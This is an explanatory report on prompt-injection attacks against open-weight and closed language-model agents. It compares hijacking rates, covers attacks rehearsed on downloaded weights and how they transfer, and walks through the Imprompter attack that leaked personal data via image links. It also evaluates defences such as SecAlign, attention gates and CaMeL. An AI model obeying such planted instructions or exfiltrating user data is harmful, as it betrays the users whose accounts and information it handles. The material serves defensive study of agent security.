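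CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) used a private test in which agents handle simulated emails, calendars and documents. For each combination of model, attacker's task and document type, CAISI used one set of scenarios to choose the most effective of 31 public attacks, then tested that attack on another set. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

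CAISI then had an automated system search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than the other open models, but not as long as the closed US ones. This second result rests on one task set by the attacker, one route of attack and five runs per model. The comparison with closed models was also uneven, because CAISI tested those through their developers' services with the usual safeguards on, including any filters outside the model, but ran the open models on its own servers without such safeguards. The open-model setup fairly reflects what an integrator gets by downloading the weights, but the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

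CAISI's evaluations of open models don't always report how often the models are hijacked. Its page on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capabilities and cost, and its page on Kimi K2 Thinking covers capabilities and censorship. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers how well the model can attack computer systems and whether it refuses to. None of the three gives a hijacking rate, so their scores don't show how the models handle a hostile email.

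At the other extreme, *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) attacked the resources that an agent relies on. It tested different models in OpenClaw, an agent framework (the software that connects a model to its tools), and kept everything else the same. The attacks succeeded 84.1% of the time with the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 89.6% with GPT-5.5, which is closed. AgentDojo's standard attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

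### What repeated tries add

An attacker can often try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Opus 4.5's contest rate of 0.5%, an attacker with 20 tries has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. At Kimi K2's rate of 4.8%, the chance is about 63%. For a 50% chance, the attacker would need about 140 tries against Opus 4.5 and about 14 against Kimi K2.

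Under this formula, even a rate of a few percent is a serious risk for an integrator whose agent reads thousands of messages from strangers. But real attempts are unlikely to be independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Some combinations of task and attack nearly always work, and others almost never do. Repeating an attack that almost never works adds little, so the average success rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts. CAISI repeated its five injection tasks 25 times each, and the average rose from 57% to 80%. If each try had independently had a 57% chance of success, the average would have reached practically 100%. The results in *On Task, Off Track* show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Three independent tries would have raised the rate for GLM-5.3 from 13.1% to about 34%, but the measured rate was 27.6%. All six models in the table fell short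 of the prediction.

However, the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 covers every attempt in the contest, and someone who has already found an attack that works can expect to succeed more often. In the reruns, attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again at least half the time. Such an attacker could send the same email to 20 people who use the same assistant and expect several successes, unless the integrator noticed after the first.

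### Rates that include jailbreaks

Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) reports much higher attack success rates for open-weight models, from 25.86% to above 92% in multi-turn conversations. These rates combine prompt injections with jailbreaks, though people sometimes quote them as prompt injection rates.

The Cisco figures also involve a different kind of attacker. In a multi-turn conversation, the attacker is the user, who reads each reply and adjusts the next message. A stranger who plants text in an email usually sees no reply and so can't adjust. The figures are evidence about how well open models keep refusing under pressure, but an integrator can't use them to estimate how often a hostile document will take over an agent.

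Open and closed models can rank differently on direct misuse and prompt injection. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of more than 50 common services and tested the two kinds of attack separately. When the user was the attacker, attacks succeeded most often against OpenClaw running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 59.6%. When the user was honest but the agent encountered a third party's instructions, agents built with Google's development kit did worst, with an attack success rate of 55.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that open models are more susceptible to direct misuse in particular.

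The gap between the two routes is even wider in OpenAI's results for its closed GPT-5.6 models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool results, about 75 times the direct rate. A single "prompt injection" score that combined the two could fall almost anywhere between these rates, depending on the mix of attacks tested.

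### Injections outside the laboratory

All these rates apply only once an attack has reached the agent. They don't measure how often that happens in ordinary use. The web scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite found injections at about one address in 100,000. At that rate, an agent reading 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would encounter one about every 100 days.

Agents don't choose pages at random. An attacker can put instructions where a particular kind of agent is likely to look, such as a product review or a code repository, or bypass the web by emailing the victim. The scan also doesn't show how many of those injections would work on a current model, or whether any agent has followed one.

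Demonstrations on real products provide some of the missing evidence. Dziemian and colleagues list several from 2024 and 2025, including attacks on Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin. Most are by Rehberger, the researcher who tested GPT-4o mini's instruction hierarchy. Like the notice about Microsoft's 365 Copilot, they prove that injection works outside simulations. But a successful attack on one product doesn't show how often agents are hijacked, and the best-known cases involve products sold by large companies. Integrators who build assistants on downloaded models have very little evidence beyond laboratory figures.

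### Does openness explain the gap?

Open models did worse on average in the contest and in the near-target tests, but attackers' access to the weights probably didn't cause the gap in the contest. Participants attacked every model through the same web page, where each model appeared under a random name. They weren't told which model they faced, so they had no way to match it to a downloaded copy. Having the weights may still help an attacker prepare in other circumstances.

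The exceptions are also evidence against openness as a cause. The model with the highest rate in the contest was closed, and so was one of the two worst in the reruns. Google cut the rerun rate by almost two-thirds between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, both of which are closed. Open models also differ widely. In *IterInject*, optimised attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time against the DeepSeek model and 17.5% against the GLM one.

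Capability is another possible explanation, since the strongest models are closed. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's contest rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but with so few models this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the questions, yet Gemini's contest rate was nearly twice as high. *INFUSE* includes cases where the more capable model was less robust, such as GPT-5, which was compromised in 26.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that more capable models were not always more robust.

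Dziemian and colleagues think that the model family and its training matter most. This fits the pattern well, since the three Claude models cluster at the bottom of the contest's range and Guo and colleagues raised GPT-5-Mini's robustness with training alone. But most of the evidence comes from ruling out other explanations. Developers seldom publish enough about their training to show which part of it helped, so "training" is partly a label for whatever the other explanations don't account for. A direct test would be to train copies of one open model in different ways and run the same attacks on each.

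Test design also explains some of the gap, though probably not all of it. CAISI's GLM-5.2 comparison left the closed models' external safeguards on. The contest organisers asked developers to turn such filters off, and the Claude and GPT models still came out ahead. Most models in the contest ran without reasoning, but Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with it. If reasoning helps, as the Kimi K2 reruns suggest, this made Kimi K2 look better than it would have on equal terms. The framework around the model matters too. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits often carried out a harmful action and only then refused it, probably because they send several tool calls at once.

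A closed model usually comes with its developer's filters, but an integrator who downloads an open model gets only the weights, as in CAISI's test, and has to add any filters separately. Any product still running DeepSeek V3.1 uses the model that contestants broke in all 29 scenarios, no matter how robust later versions are.

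## What does an attacker gain by downloading the same model?

Participants in the injection contest didn't know which model they were attacking. Attackers of a real product may well know, and if the model is open, they can download it. They can then inspect its weights, its activations and the exact probability it assigns to every possible next token. They can also practise in private, trying as many injections as their hardware allows, whereas a company that serves the model can log their attempts, limit how many they make and close their accounts.

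Rehearsing on a private copy of the model is especially useful to an attacker who emails someone else's assistant and gets no reply. On the copy, the attacker sees every reply and tool call, and can revise the email until it works. Attackers can also rehearse on a closed model by building a similar agent through the developer's API, but then the developer can watch them.

### Gradients against trial and error

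Automated attacks change a piece of text, check whether the change brought the model closer to the attacker's goal, and repeat. Gradient-based search needs the model's weights to calculate which token substitutions should make a particular reply more likely. The resulting text usually looks like gibberish. Other searches need only the model's responses. One language model writes readable injections, another scores how the agent reacted, and the search continues from the best attempts.

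Researchers at ETH Zurich compared the two approaches in the June 2026 paper *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They combined five user tasks with four injection tasks in each of AgentDojo's four settings, which gave 80 task pairs. They attacked two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and the closed GPT-5. They ran each method four times and tested every resulting injection six times.

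On Qwen3-4B, the search without access to the weights succeeded in about 45% of trials, compared with about 24% for the gradient-based search. It also took less time, at 0.6 hours per run, while a gradient-based attack on a single task took 1.5 hours. The researchers compared the two only on Qwen3-4B because they found no software that could serve Gemma3-4B with tools in the way their search required.

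The researchers then replaced the gradient-guided substitutions with random ones and kept everything else the same. In the two settings where they tried this, random substitutions succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided ones about 25%. So the gradient, which nobody can compute without the weights, gave no visible benefit. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) had also found gradient methods the least effective of those they tried on AgentDojo.

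A private copy is still useful. The random version had to read the model's probabilities to decide which substitutions to keep, and each run scored 256 candidates at each of 800 steps, about 205,000 in all. The same run would take 16 years through a chat product that allows 35 conversations a day. Trial and error on this scale is practical only on a model that the attacker controls, or with a host that tolerates the traffic and reveals the probabilities.

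The search with readable injections needs far fewer attempts. Its settings imply a limit of roughly a hundred candidates per run, and a generic injection often worked on Qwen3-4B on the first attempt. An attacker could run such a search through an ordinary account, as the researchers did with GPT-5. The search succeeded in under 5% of trials on GPT-5, though the version built to work on many tasks hijacked the agent at least once on 30% of the task pairs. A private copy mostly adds secrecy here, because nobody else sees a hundred variations on the same injection.

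These results suggest that being able to rehearse helps an attacker more than having the weights. No experiment has tested this directly by giving the same attacker a private copy in one condition and a monitored account in the other. The weights may matter more against models trained specifically to resist injection, because other researchers have used weights to get past such defences.

Which model wrote the injections mattered more than access to the weights. When the researchers used GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 to write them, the success rate of general-purpose attacks on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. The writing model sometimes refused to help, and sometimes produced an injection that warned its target not to trust it. The rehearsal was only partly private, because the target ran on the researchers' own hardware but OpenAI served the model that wrote the attacks and could have noticed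 them.

Some open models are so easy to hijack that an attacker has no reason to test attacks on a downloaded copy first. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) hid simple hand-written instructions in long documents and gave the documents to small open models. With Llama-3.1-8B, every type of instruction they tried succeeded on all 100 synthetic academic papers and all 100 synthetic résumés. Summaries of email threads were harder to manipulate. Most types succeeded 20% to 25% of the time, though one that impersonated someone in authority succeeded 70% of the time. These attacks are easier than the ones in AgentDojo because they changed only what the model wrote, such as a paper's rating, and didn't require a tool call.

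### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attack rehearsed on a downloaded model is useful only if it also works on the model inside the product, which may be a larger version or a different model. Security researchers call this transfer. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* measured it for gradient-based attacks by running attacks built on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models. The test included attacks built for a single task and attacks built for many.

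| Model attacked | Built for one task | Built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The test covered 20 task pairs and used only attacks that had already worked on Qwen3-4B at least once, so an average attack would succeed less often. A real attacker would make the same selection by trying attacks on a private copy and discarding the failures before sending anything. For an integrator that runs a large Qwen3 model, a success rate of 22% to 36% from attacks prepared on a version with 4 billion parameters is a serious weakness. The attacker wouldn't need hardware big enough to run the model in the product.

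The researchers conclude that attacks transfer within a model family and mostly fail outside it. The evidence that they fail outside it is weaker, because every model tested outside the Qwen family was also a closed model from a leading developer. GPT-5 resisted even the attacks built directly against it, so a low transfer rate could reflect its general robustness as much as its belonging to a different family. A fairer test would include weaker open models from other developers, such as Llama or Gemma. The result also depends on a single, very small source model.

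The study also did not test whether the more successful, readable injections transfer. However, it reports that the crude claims of authority that worked on Qwen3-4B largely failed on GPT-5, and it cites 95 attacks from the injection contest that beat a Qwen model but no closed one. Jailbreaks, by contrast, have transferred to closed models at high rates in *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which developed misleading conversations on an open model and replayed them on closed frontier models. Among open models, the conversations transferred unevenly, and the largest model resisted many that had worked on others. A persuasive conversation may depend less on one model's quirks than a string of odd tokens does, but jailbreaks and injections are different enough that this is only a plausible explanation.

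### Derivatives trained by other companies

An outsider can't download an integrator's private derivative. The larger Qwen3 models don't show how well attacks would transfer to a derivative, because the same developer trained all the Qwen3 models. A derivative starts from the weights the attacker has, which should make transfer easier, but the extra training may undo some of the similarity.

The closest evidence comes from jailbreaks. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who has the public parent model but can't query the derivative. They trained five derivatives of each of eight open chat models on public collections of general instructions, code or mathematics. They made jailbreaks using only what such an attacker would have and tried them on the derivatives.

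A standard gradient method, applied to the parent, produced jailbreaks that worked in 9% to 40% of attempts against the derivatives, depending on the parent. The same method reached 30% to 70% when the researchers gave it the derivatives' own weights, so the extra training protected the derivatives to some extent. But Tan and colleagues also designed an attack that uses signals inside the parent to predict which jailbreaks will still work after further training, and it succeeded in 63% to 89% of attempts. Several jailbreak methods that used no knowledge of the parent mostly stayed below 25%.

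This attack is the strongest evidence that the weights themselves help an attacker, since its stronger method reads the parent model's internal activations, which requires having the weights. The attacker also rehearses more elaborately, training a few substitute derivatives to learn what survives. Training the derivatives further on human preferences, a common way to make a model safer, lowered the success rates only to between 54% and 76%.

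Knowing the exact parent mattered less than these figures suggest. When Tan and colleagues made jailbreaks on the wrong parent, many combinations still exceeded 60%, although the right parent usually did better. This is hard to reconcile with the sharp boundary between model families in the ETH results. The two studies differ in the attack's goal, the method and the age of the models, and it isn't clear which of these explains the discrepancy.

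*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025) offers an explanation for why derivatives inherit weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He collected ten answers to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts from each of 20 open models. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents text by checking whether both place the same harmless prompts close together internally. A jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other more reliably when the two were similar, and no highly similar pair had weak transfer. A lightly fine-tuned derivative probably resembles its parent closely, so an attacker should expect jailbreaks that work on the parent to work on the derivative.

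An attacker can also obtain a similar model through training. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to ordinary questions, which made the two more alike internally and improved the transfer of jailbreaks. An attacker could in principle do this with a closed model, but would first have to collect thousands of answers from it. Someone who downloads the parent of a derivative already has a similar model without doing that work.

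Further training can also work against the attacker if the integrator designs it to. In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a small amount of added training to lead automated searches towards dead ends, or towards jailbreaks that contain recognisable rare tokens. Across three open models, the training reduced the jailbreak success rate from 53% to about 8%, and most of the remaining successes were traceable. Ordinary training on customer-service transcripts or company documents doesn't have this aim, so the result is weak evidence about typical derivatives.

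All of this evidence concerns harmful requests from users. Apparently no one has published a test of injections that were developed on a public parent model and then tried on derivatives trained by other companies. The ETH results and the jailbreak research make it likely that some injections would still work on the derivatives, but any percentage for a particular commercial derivative would be a guess.

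### Attacks on LeChat and ChatGLM

By October 2024, Fu, Li and colleagues had shown in *Imprompter* that attacks computed on open weights could work on live products. They attacked Mistral's chat assistant LeChat and the Chinese assistant ChatGLM. They didn't know exactly which weights either product used, but assumed the weights were close to those of two open releases, Mistral Nemo and GLM-4-9B. They computed the attack texts on those open models, usually in less than a day on a single graphics processor.

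The texts looked meaningless to a person. In the main test, they made the assistant gather personal details from the conversation and put them in the address of an image. The user's browser then sent the details to the attacker's server when it loaded the image. Fu and colleagues imagined a job applicant who copies a promising prompt from a website, pastes it in beside a cover letter and sees an empty reply.

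The paper's abstract gives a success rate of nearly 80% for LeChat, but the detailed results are more mixed. The attack triggered the image link in all 25 test conversations, and 70.4% of the items it sent were personal details, compared with 79.8% on the open model. On average, it captured 41.2% of the personal details in a conversation. The 70.4% figure understates the attack's precision because some of the other items described what the user was doing, which the attack was also meant to collect.

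ChatGLM was less predictable. One attack text triggered the link in 96% of conversations but leaked nothing useful. Another triggered it in 92% and captured 63% of the personal details, far more than it had on GLM-4-9B. Fu and colleagues suspected that the product ran a much larger and substantially different model. If so, testing on a poorly matched model still produced a working attack, but was a bad way to predict which one would work.

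Fu and colleagues also tried hand-written instructions on both products. These triggered the link in 44% of conversations on LeChat and 40% on ChatGLM, and when the link was triggered, it captured about 48% of the details. Multiplying the two rates shows that the computed text captured about twice as much as the hand-written text on LeChat, and that the better of the two computed texts captured about three times as much on ChatGLM. The computed text also hid its purpose from the user. But the experiment doesn't show that these gains required the weights, since it didn't include a search that used only the model's responses.

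Open models let the researchers develop their attacks before they approached either live product. Doing that work under the products' usage limits would have been impractical. Both products allowed only about 35 of the test conversations a day, so the researchers tested each attack once per conversation, instead of three times as they had on their own machines. In a larger test with 98 conversations, they had to leave out the hand-written instructions.

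In the product tests, the attack text was in the user's own message, so it arrived with the user's authority. Fu and colleagues argue that a web page or an email could carry the same text, but they didn't test that on LeChat or ChatGLM.

The researchers told Mistral about the flaw on 9 September 2024. Mistral replied promptly, rated it medium severity, and on 13 September stopped LeChat from displaying images from external addresses. The researchers confirmed that this worked. Willison (2024) commented that all chat interfaces should restrict images this way. The researchers first contacted the ChatGLM team on 18 September and, after several attempts through different channels, heard shortly before publication that the team had begun working on the problem.

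Mistral's fix stopped LeChat from loading the image, which was how the data got out. It didn't change the model's weights, so the model could still write the link. Other companies that had built on the downloadable Mistral Nemo had to make the same fix themselves if their products displayed external images.

### Hidden prompts and unfamiliar tools

A model is only part of a product, so an outsider who downloads it still doesn't know the integrator's system prompt, tools or filters, or what the user will ask. Some integrators also don't announce which model they use, although that can become public, as Cursor's use of Kimi did. For any of these reasons, an attack that works perfectly on the downloaded model could still fail in the product.

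*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested part of this objection. The researchers built general-purpose injections from 18 task pairs in three of AgentDojo's settings, then tried them on the travel setting, whose tasks and tools they had not used to build the injections. On Qwen3-4B, the readable injections worked almost as well there as on familiar tasks, and overall they did no worse than injections tailored to a single task. An attacker targeting a weak model therefore doesn't need to know what the user will ask.

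The attacker also doesn't need the exact tool descriptions that the product gives the model. Many products share the same basic tools. Fu and colleagues surveyed existing agents and found that most could open web addresses in some way, so they chose to exploit that ability. Their attack on LeChat worked despite whatever instructions Mistral had given the model.

The objection is stronger for robust models. On GPT-5, the general-purpose injections that worked in the other settings failed every time in the travel setting. The attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 relied less on commands and more on fitting the context. One looked like the payment details a user would expect on a bill, and another presented the harmful action as a step needed to complete the user's request. To write text like this, an attacker has to know what kinds of documents the agent reads and what people use it for.

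The ETH researchers also gave their attackers more information than a stranger would have, including the prompt format and tool descriptions. Their results for unfamiliar tasks therefore overstate how well a stranger would do. The study tested agents without added defences such as filters, and a downloaded model doesn't include the integrator's filters for an attacker to practise against.

If the product is open to the public, an attacker can fill some of these gaps by opening an account and asking ordinary questions. That takes far fewer suspicious queries than developing an attack there from scratch. For an internal company assistant, which outsiders can reach only by sending it an email or a document, the attacker has to guess, and a copy of the weights doesn't help. If open models keep getting more robust, as the low success rates of AgentDojo's standard attacks against the 2026 models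 suggest, those guesses will matter more.

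## Who can fix the flaw, the model developer or the product builder?

Mistral could fix LeChat's data leak within days because it both trained the model and ran the product. A company that only publishes weights can train a better release, but it can't alter the copies people have already downloaded, so someone closer to the product has to protect those.

### What each party can change

Developers influence security mainly through training, such as the instruction-hierarchy training OpenAI gave gpt-oss. They also design the chat template and can publish test results that help integrators choose a model. But when a better release appears, a product keeps the old weakness until its integrator decides to switch, tests the product again and, if it trained its own derivative, repeats that training.

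A closed developer can act faster. OpenAI, for example, runs its model itself, so it can offer an improvement to all its customers at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that robustness to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in the company's own tests, which means the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train the model and to run these tests, so unfamiliar attacks may succeed more often.

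The developer of a closed model can also add safeguards around it. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card of May 2026, reports that attempts to hijack a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Most of the protection in that test came from outside the weights, so downloading the weights alone would not provide it.

The host applies the chat template, decides which version of the model to serve, and can filter inputs and outputs. It can also run detectors on the model's activations, which a closed developer's customers never see. A host that improves its filters protects every integrator it serves, much as a closed developer does. But it usually doesn't know what a product's tools do, or whom an email assistant should be allowed to write to.

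The integrator knows which tools the agent has, because it chose them. It also decides which files and accounts the agent can reach, which actions need the user's approval, and how the product displays the model's output. The Frontier Model Forum lists further measures for companies that deploy agents, including running them in an isolated environment, watching for unusual behaviour and keeping logs for later investigation. An integrator that runs the model on its own servers is also the host and has to do both jobs.

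Users have some control too, since they grant the permissions, but they can only choose among the options that the integrator offers.

### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Meta's SecAlign is the best-known attempt to build resistance to prompt injection into an open model. Its main version is Llama 3.3 70B with further training. *Meta SecAlign* (2025) argues that open defences are needed because companies such as OpenAI and Google have not released the code and data behind theirs, so other researchers can't reproduce or properly compare them.

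*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SecAlign's training. Each example contains a user's instruction and some text to work on, with a second instruction planted in the text. It also includes two answers, one that follows the user's instruction and one that follows the planted instruction. Direct preference optimisation then makes the model more likely to give the first answer and less likely to give the second. The examples come from a general collection of instructions and answers that has no agent tasks. SecAlign also adds a separate role for untrusted text, and the software around the model has to put tool results in that role.

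This works well against fixed attacks. When Shilov and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack on both versions of the model, it succeeded 23.1% of the time against the ordinary Llama and 2.1% of the time against SecAlign. SecAlign also completed more of the users' tasks when there was no attack (67.0%, compared with 53.7%), which its developers had not expected.

SecAlign did less well in the public injection contest, where people could adapt their attacks. Dziemian and colleagues group it with the other open-weight models, which they describe as generally less robust. In the sample of successful attacks that the organisers reran, 217 had beaten SecAlign, compared with 211 for Kimi K2 and 44 for Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.5 faced more scenarios. The contest didn't include the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, so we can't tell from it how much SecAlign's training helped.

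An automated attacker that adapts produced similar results. Shilov and colleagues trained a small language model to turn an attacker's goal into an injection, rewarding it when the target model complied. They tested it on 100 new goals from InjecAgent, an older benchmark for agents that use tools. The strongest version hijacked the ordinary Llama 99% of the time and SecAlign 82%. A fixed attack on the same goals succeeded against SecAlign only 5% of the time.

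The training also has drawbacks that a security score doesn't measure. A model can avoid an injection by treating the planted text as data or by ignoring part of the document. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a research note, points out that most evaluations check only whether the model obeyed the injection and whether its answer was still useful. The accompanying project, *SecFid*, also scores fidelity, which falls when a model leaves out material it should have processed. SecAlign scored 99.3% for security on two Llama models, but only 71.0% to 73.9% for fidelity. The undefended Llama 3.3 70B scored 47.8% for security and 96.5% for fidelity. An email assistant with low fidelity might resist a stranger's instruction but also leave a colleague's request out of its summary.

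SecAlign also has trouble when a trusted message contains several questions. Shilov and colleagues gave it standard knowledge tests in which five solved examples precede the real question. On one test it scored 16.1%, compared with 56.3% for the ordinary Llama. It often got the question wrong because it answered one of the examples instead. In longer conversations, it sometimes returned to an earlier request. When a user asked about Thai food and then made a request about chocolate chip cookies, it replied with a recipe for pad thai, and it continued the recipe when the user changed the subject again.

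These failures may come from the narrow training examples, most of which contain a single exchange. Shilov and colleagues think more varied data would probably help. For now, an integrator who switches to SecAlign has to test the product's ordinary functions as well as its security. In one test with emails from the LLMail-Inject challenge, SecAlign was hijacked 12.7% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the ordinary Llama. The user had asked only for a summary, but SecAlign made a tool call in about 30% of its answers, sometimes with details the attacker had supplied.

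### Attention gates

Shilov and colleagues published their own defence in October 2026. It leaves the model's original weights unchanged and adds a small set of gates to its attention mechanism. Each of the model's many attention heads sets how strongly one token draws on each earlier token. The researchers label every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. In a typical agent, the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own text are trusted, and tool results are untrusted.

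An attention head normally gives an earlier token j a share of its attention proportional to exp(sⱼ), where sⱼ is the token's score. With a gate, the share is proportional to σ(g) × exp(sⱼ), where g is a learned number and σ(g) lies between 0 and 1. Each head has its own g for each combination of labels. If a head would have split its attention equally between a user's request and a stranger's command, a gate of σ(g) = 0.1 on the untrusted command changes the split to about 91% and 9%.

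The gates are set separately for each attention head because the model still has to read the email. A head that helps the model follow instructions can largely ignore untrusted text, while another still extracts facts from it. When the researchers instead reduced attention to untrusted text equally in every head, the model completed fewer tasks at a similar level of security. Gpt-oss-20b needs only 18,432 gate values, which the researchers trained on the same examples they used for SecAlign. With the gates, the role probes from the role confusion work identified tool results more accurately, and injected text scored lower as user text.

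The table compares three versions of gpt-oss-20b on the same 100 InjecAgent goals. Shilov and colleagues trained the SecAlign version themselves using Meta's method. For the trained attacker, the table gives the highest rate among several attackers.

| Attack | No added defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained attacker without access to the weights | 97% | 85% | 10% |
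| Search using the weights, full computing budget | 95% | 100% | 90% |

The gates helped most against the trained attacker, which learned only from whether its injections worked. The 10% applies when the models reasoned at a medium setting, and at a low setting the highest rate against the gates was 36%. The attacker trained against the gated model was also weaker than one trained against SecAlign, probably because it succeeded too rarely in training to learn much. A better training method might therefore raise the 10%.

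The last row is a white-box test, where the attacker can read the weights and the gates. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol revise an existing attack over 50 rounds to defeat the gates, using six practice cases from AgentDojo. They then ran the result on the 100 InjecAgent goals, which they had set aside before training the other attacker. They chose these goals without regard to whether earlier attacks had failed on them. A case counted as a success if any text found within the computing budget worked. If only the text the search would have returned at the end is counted, the success rates were 90%, 100% and 84%.

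Shilov and colleagues also ran the white-box attack on 100 AgentDojo cases, which they did select for difficulty. They started with 921 pairs of user and injection tasks and kept the 675 on which a fixed attack had failed against all three versions. Limits on memory and the number of tool calls reduced these to 187, from which they took 100. Success rates on this set don't represent AgentDojo as a whole, but they allow a fair comparison of the three versions, because all three had resisted the fixed attack in every case.

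On both sets, the gates roughly tripled the computation the attack needed. To succeed in half the InjecAgent cases, the attacker needed about 3 × 10¹⁶ calculations per case against the gates, and just under 10¹⁶ against either of the other versions. That increase may deter someone sending mass spam, but it is a small obstacle to anyone who wants the contents of a particular company's mailbox.

The same white-box attack had succeeded against the gates in only 2% of the InjecAgent cases before GPT-5.6 Sol revised it. If the researchers had tested only the earlier version, the gates would have looked almost impossible to defeat.

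On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the revised attack succeeded in 12 of 20 cases without a defence, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with the gates. Both defences seem to help there, but 20 cases are too few to rank them.

If an integrator adds gates to its own copy of a model and keeps them private, an attacker may have only the public model to train against. The attacker trained against the undefended gpt-oss-20b succeeded 95% of the time on that model, 27% on the SecAlign version and 5% on the gated one. This is close to the missing test of whether injections that work on a public model also work on other companies' derivatives. But most integrators train their models for purposes other than resisting injections, so an ordinary derivative would probably resist less.

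Open weights also help defenders. Researchers at Imperial College London and several German institutes added the gates to models from Meta and OpenAI without a new release from either company. A host or integrator could do the same, but a customer of a closed model could not. The host would have to run software that applies the gates, and someone would have to label the incoming text correctly, because the gates don't protect against a web page that the product labels as trusted.

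The gates also have drawbacks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Llama completed 18.3% of tasks with gates and 33.7% without. In a test that asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise emails and report any injected instructions, the gates reduced the share it reported from 11.0% to 3.1%, so a user would be less likely to learn about an attempted attack.

### Designs that limit what a hijacked model can do

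Integrators can also assume that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions, and design the product to limit the damage. One such design, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted language. As the Frontier Model Forum explains, a separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security policies on it.

If the user of an email assistant asks for a project summary, the program contains steps for searching and summarising but none for sending. A stranger's email can pass through those steps as data, but it can't add a new one. If the user asks the assistant to send the summary to a colleague, a policy can reject any address that didn't come from the user or the address book. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

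A strict plan has two weaknesses. Shilov and colleagues note that CaMeL doesn't stop injections that only change what the model writes, such as by biasing a summary. A task is also hard to plan in advance when the next step depends on what the agent reads. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 published defences and concluded that 34 can't handle such tasks.

Wang and colleagues also measured several defences on a benchmark of such tasks, using agents on GPT-4o-mini, an older closed model. Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy, cut the success of two kinds of attack to nearly zero, one that made the agent call a different tool and one that abused the user's permission to follow a document. But agents with Progent completed fewer than 30% of tasks even when not under attack. They also ran faster than undefended agents, because Progent often ended a task early by refusing it.

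The same defences did little against attacks that changed only a detail of a tool call, such as the account number for a payment, and not the choice of tool. A policy that checks only whether the agent may make payments allows such a call. An agent protected by Task Shield, which uses a second language model to check whether each action serves the user's request, took more than three times as long as an undefended one.

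These figures are a reason to be cautious about strict policies in open-ended products, but they are less relevant to narrow products. An integrator whose agent only looks up orders and books returns can write a tight policy without blocking much that customers want. The exact figures may differ for agents on open models, which Wang and colleagues didn't test.

Simpler measures are easier to add but less reliable. In a test by Shilov and colleagues, repeating the user's request after the untrusted text cut the success rate of a basic injection against Llama 3.3 70B from 46% to 10% without changing the weights. A more forceful injection still succeeded 59% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that similar reminders and markers added little security, though they hardly affected the number of completed tasks.

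Checks on tool calls can fail too. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI found inadequate command filters in 10 of the 11 agents it examined.

Checking whether a user has the authority to do something is often simpler than judging whether a command looks dangerous. TechRepublic describes a test in which GPT-Red got an AI agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office to cancel another customer's order. Ordinary software could have blocked the cancellation by checking who had placed the order, regardless of the model's output.

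### Who would fix the email assistant

In the email example, a stranger's message got the assistant to send a profit forecast from the user's account. Several parties could have stopped this at different points.

| Fix | Who can make it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train the next release to resist instructions in tool results | Developer | Products that still run the old weights, and attacks that beat the new ones |
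| Make sure that role markers typed into an email reach the model as ordinary text | Host | Injections that don't use markers |
| Screen retrieved emails for injections | Host or integrator | Wordings that the filter misses |
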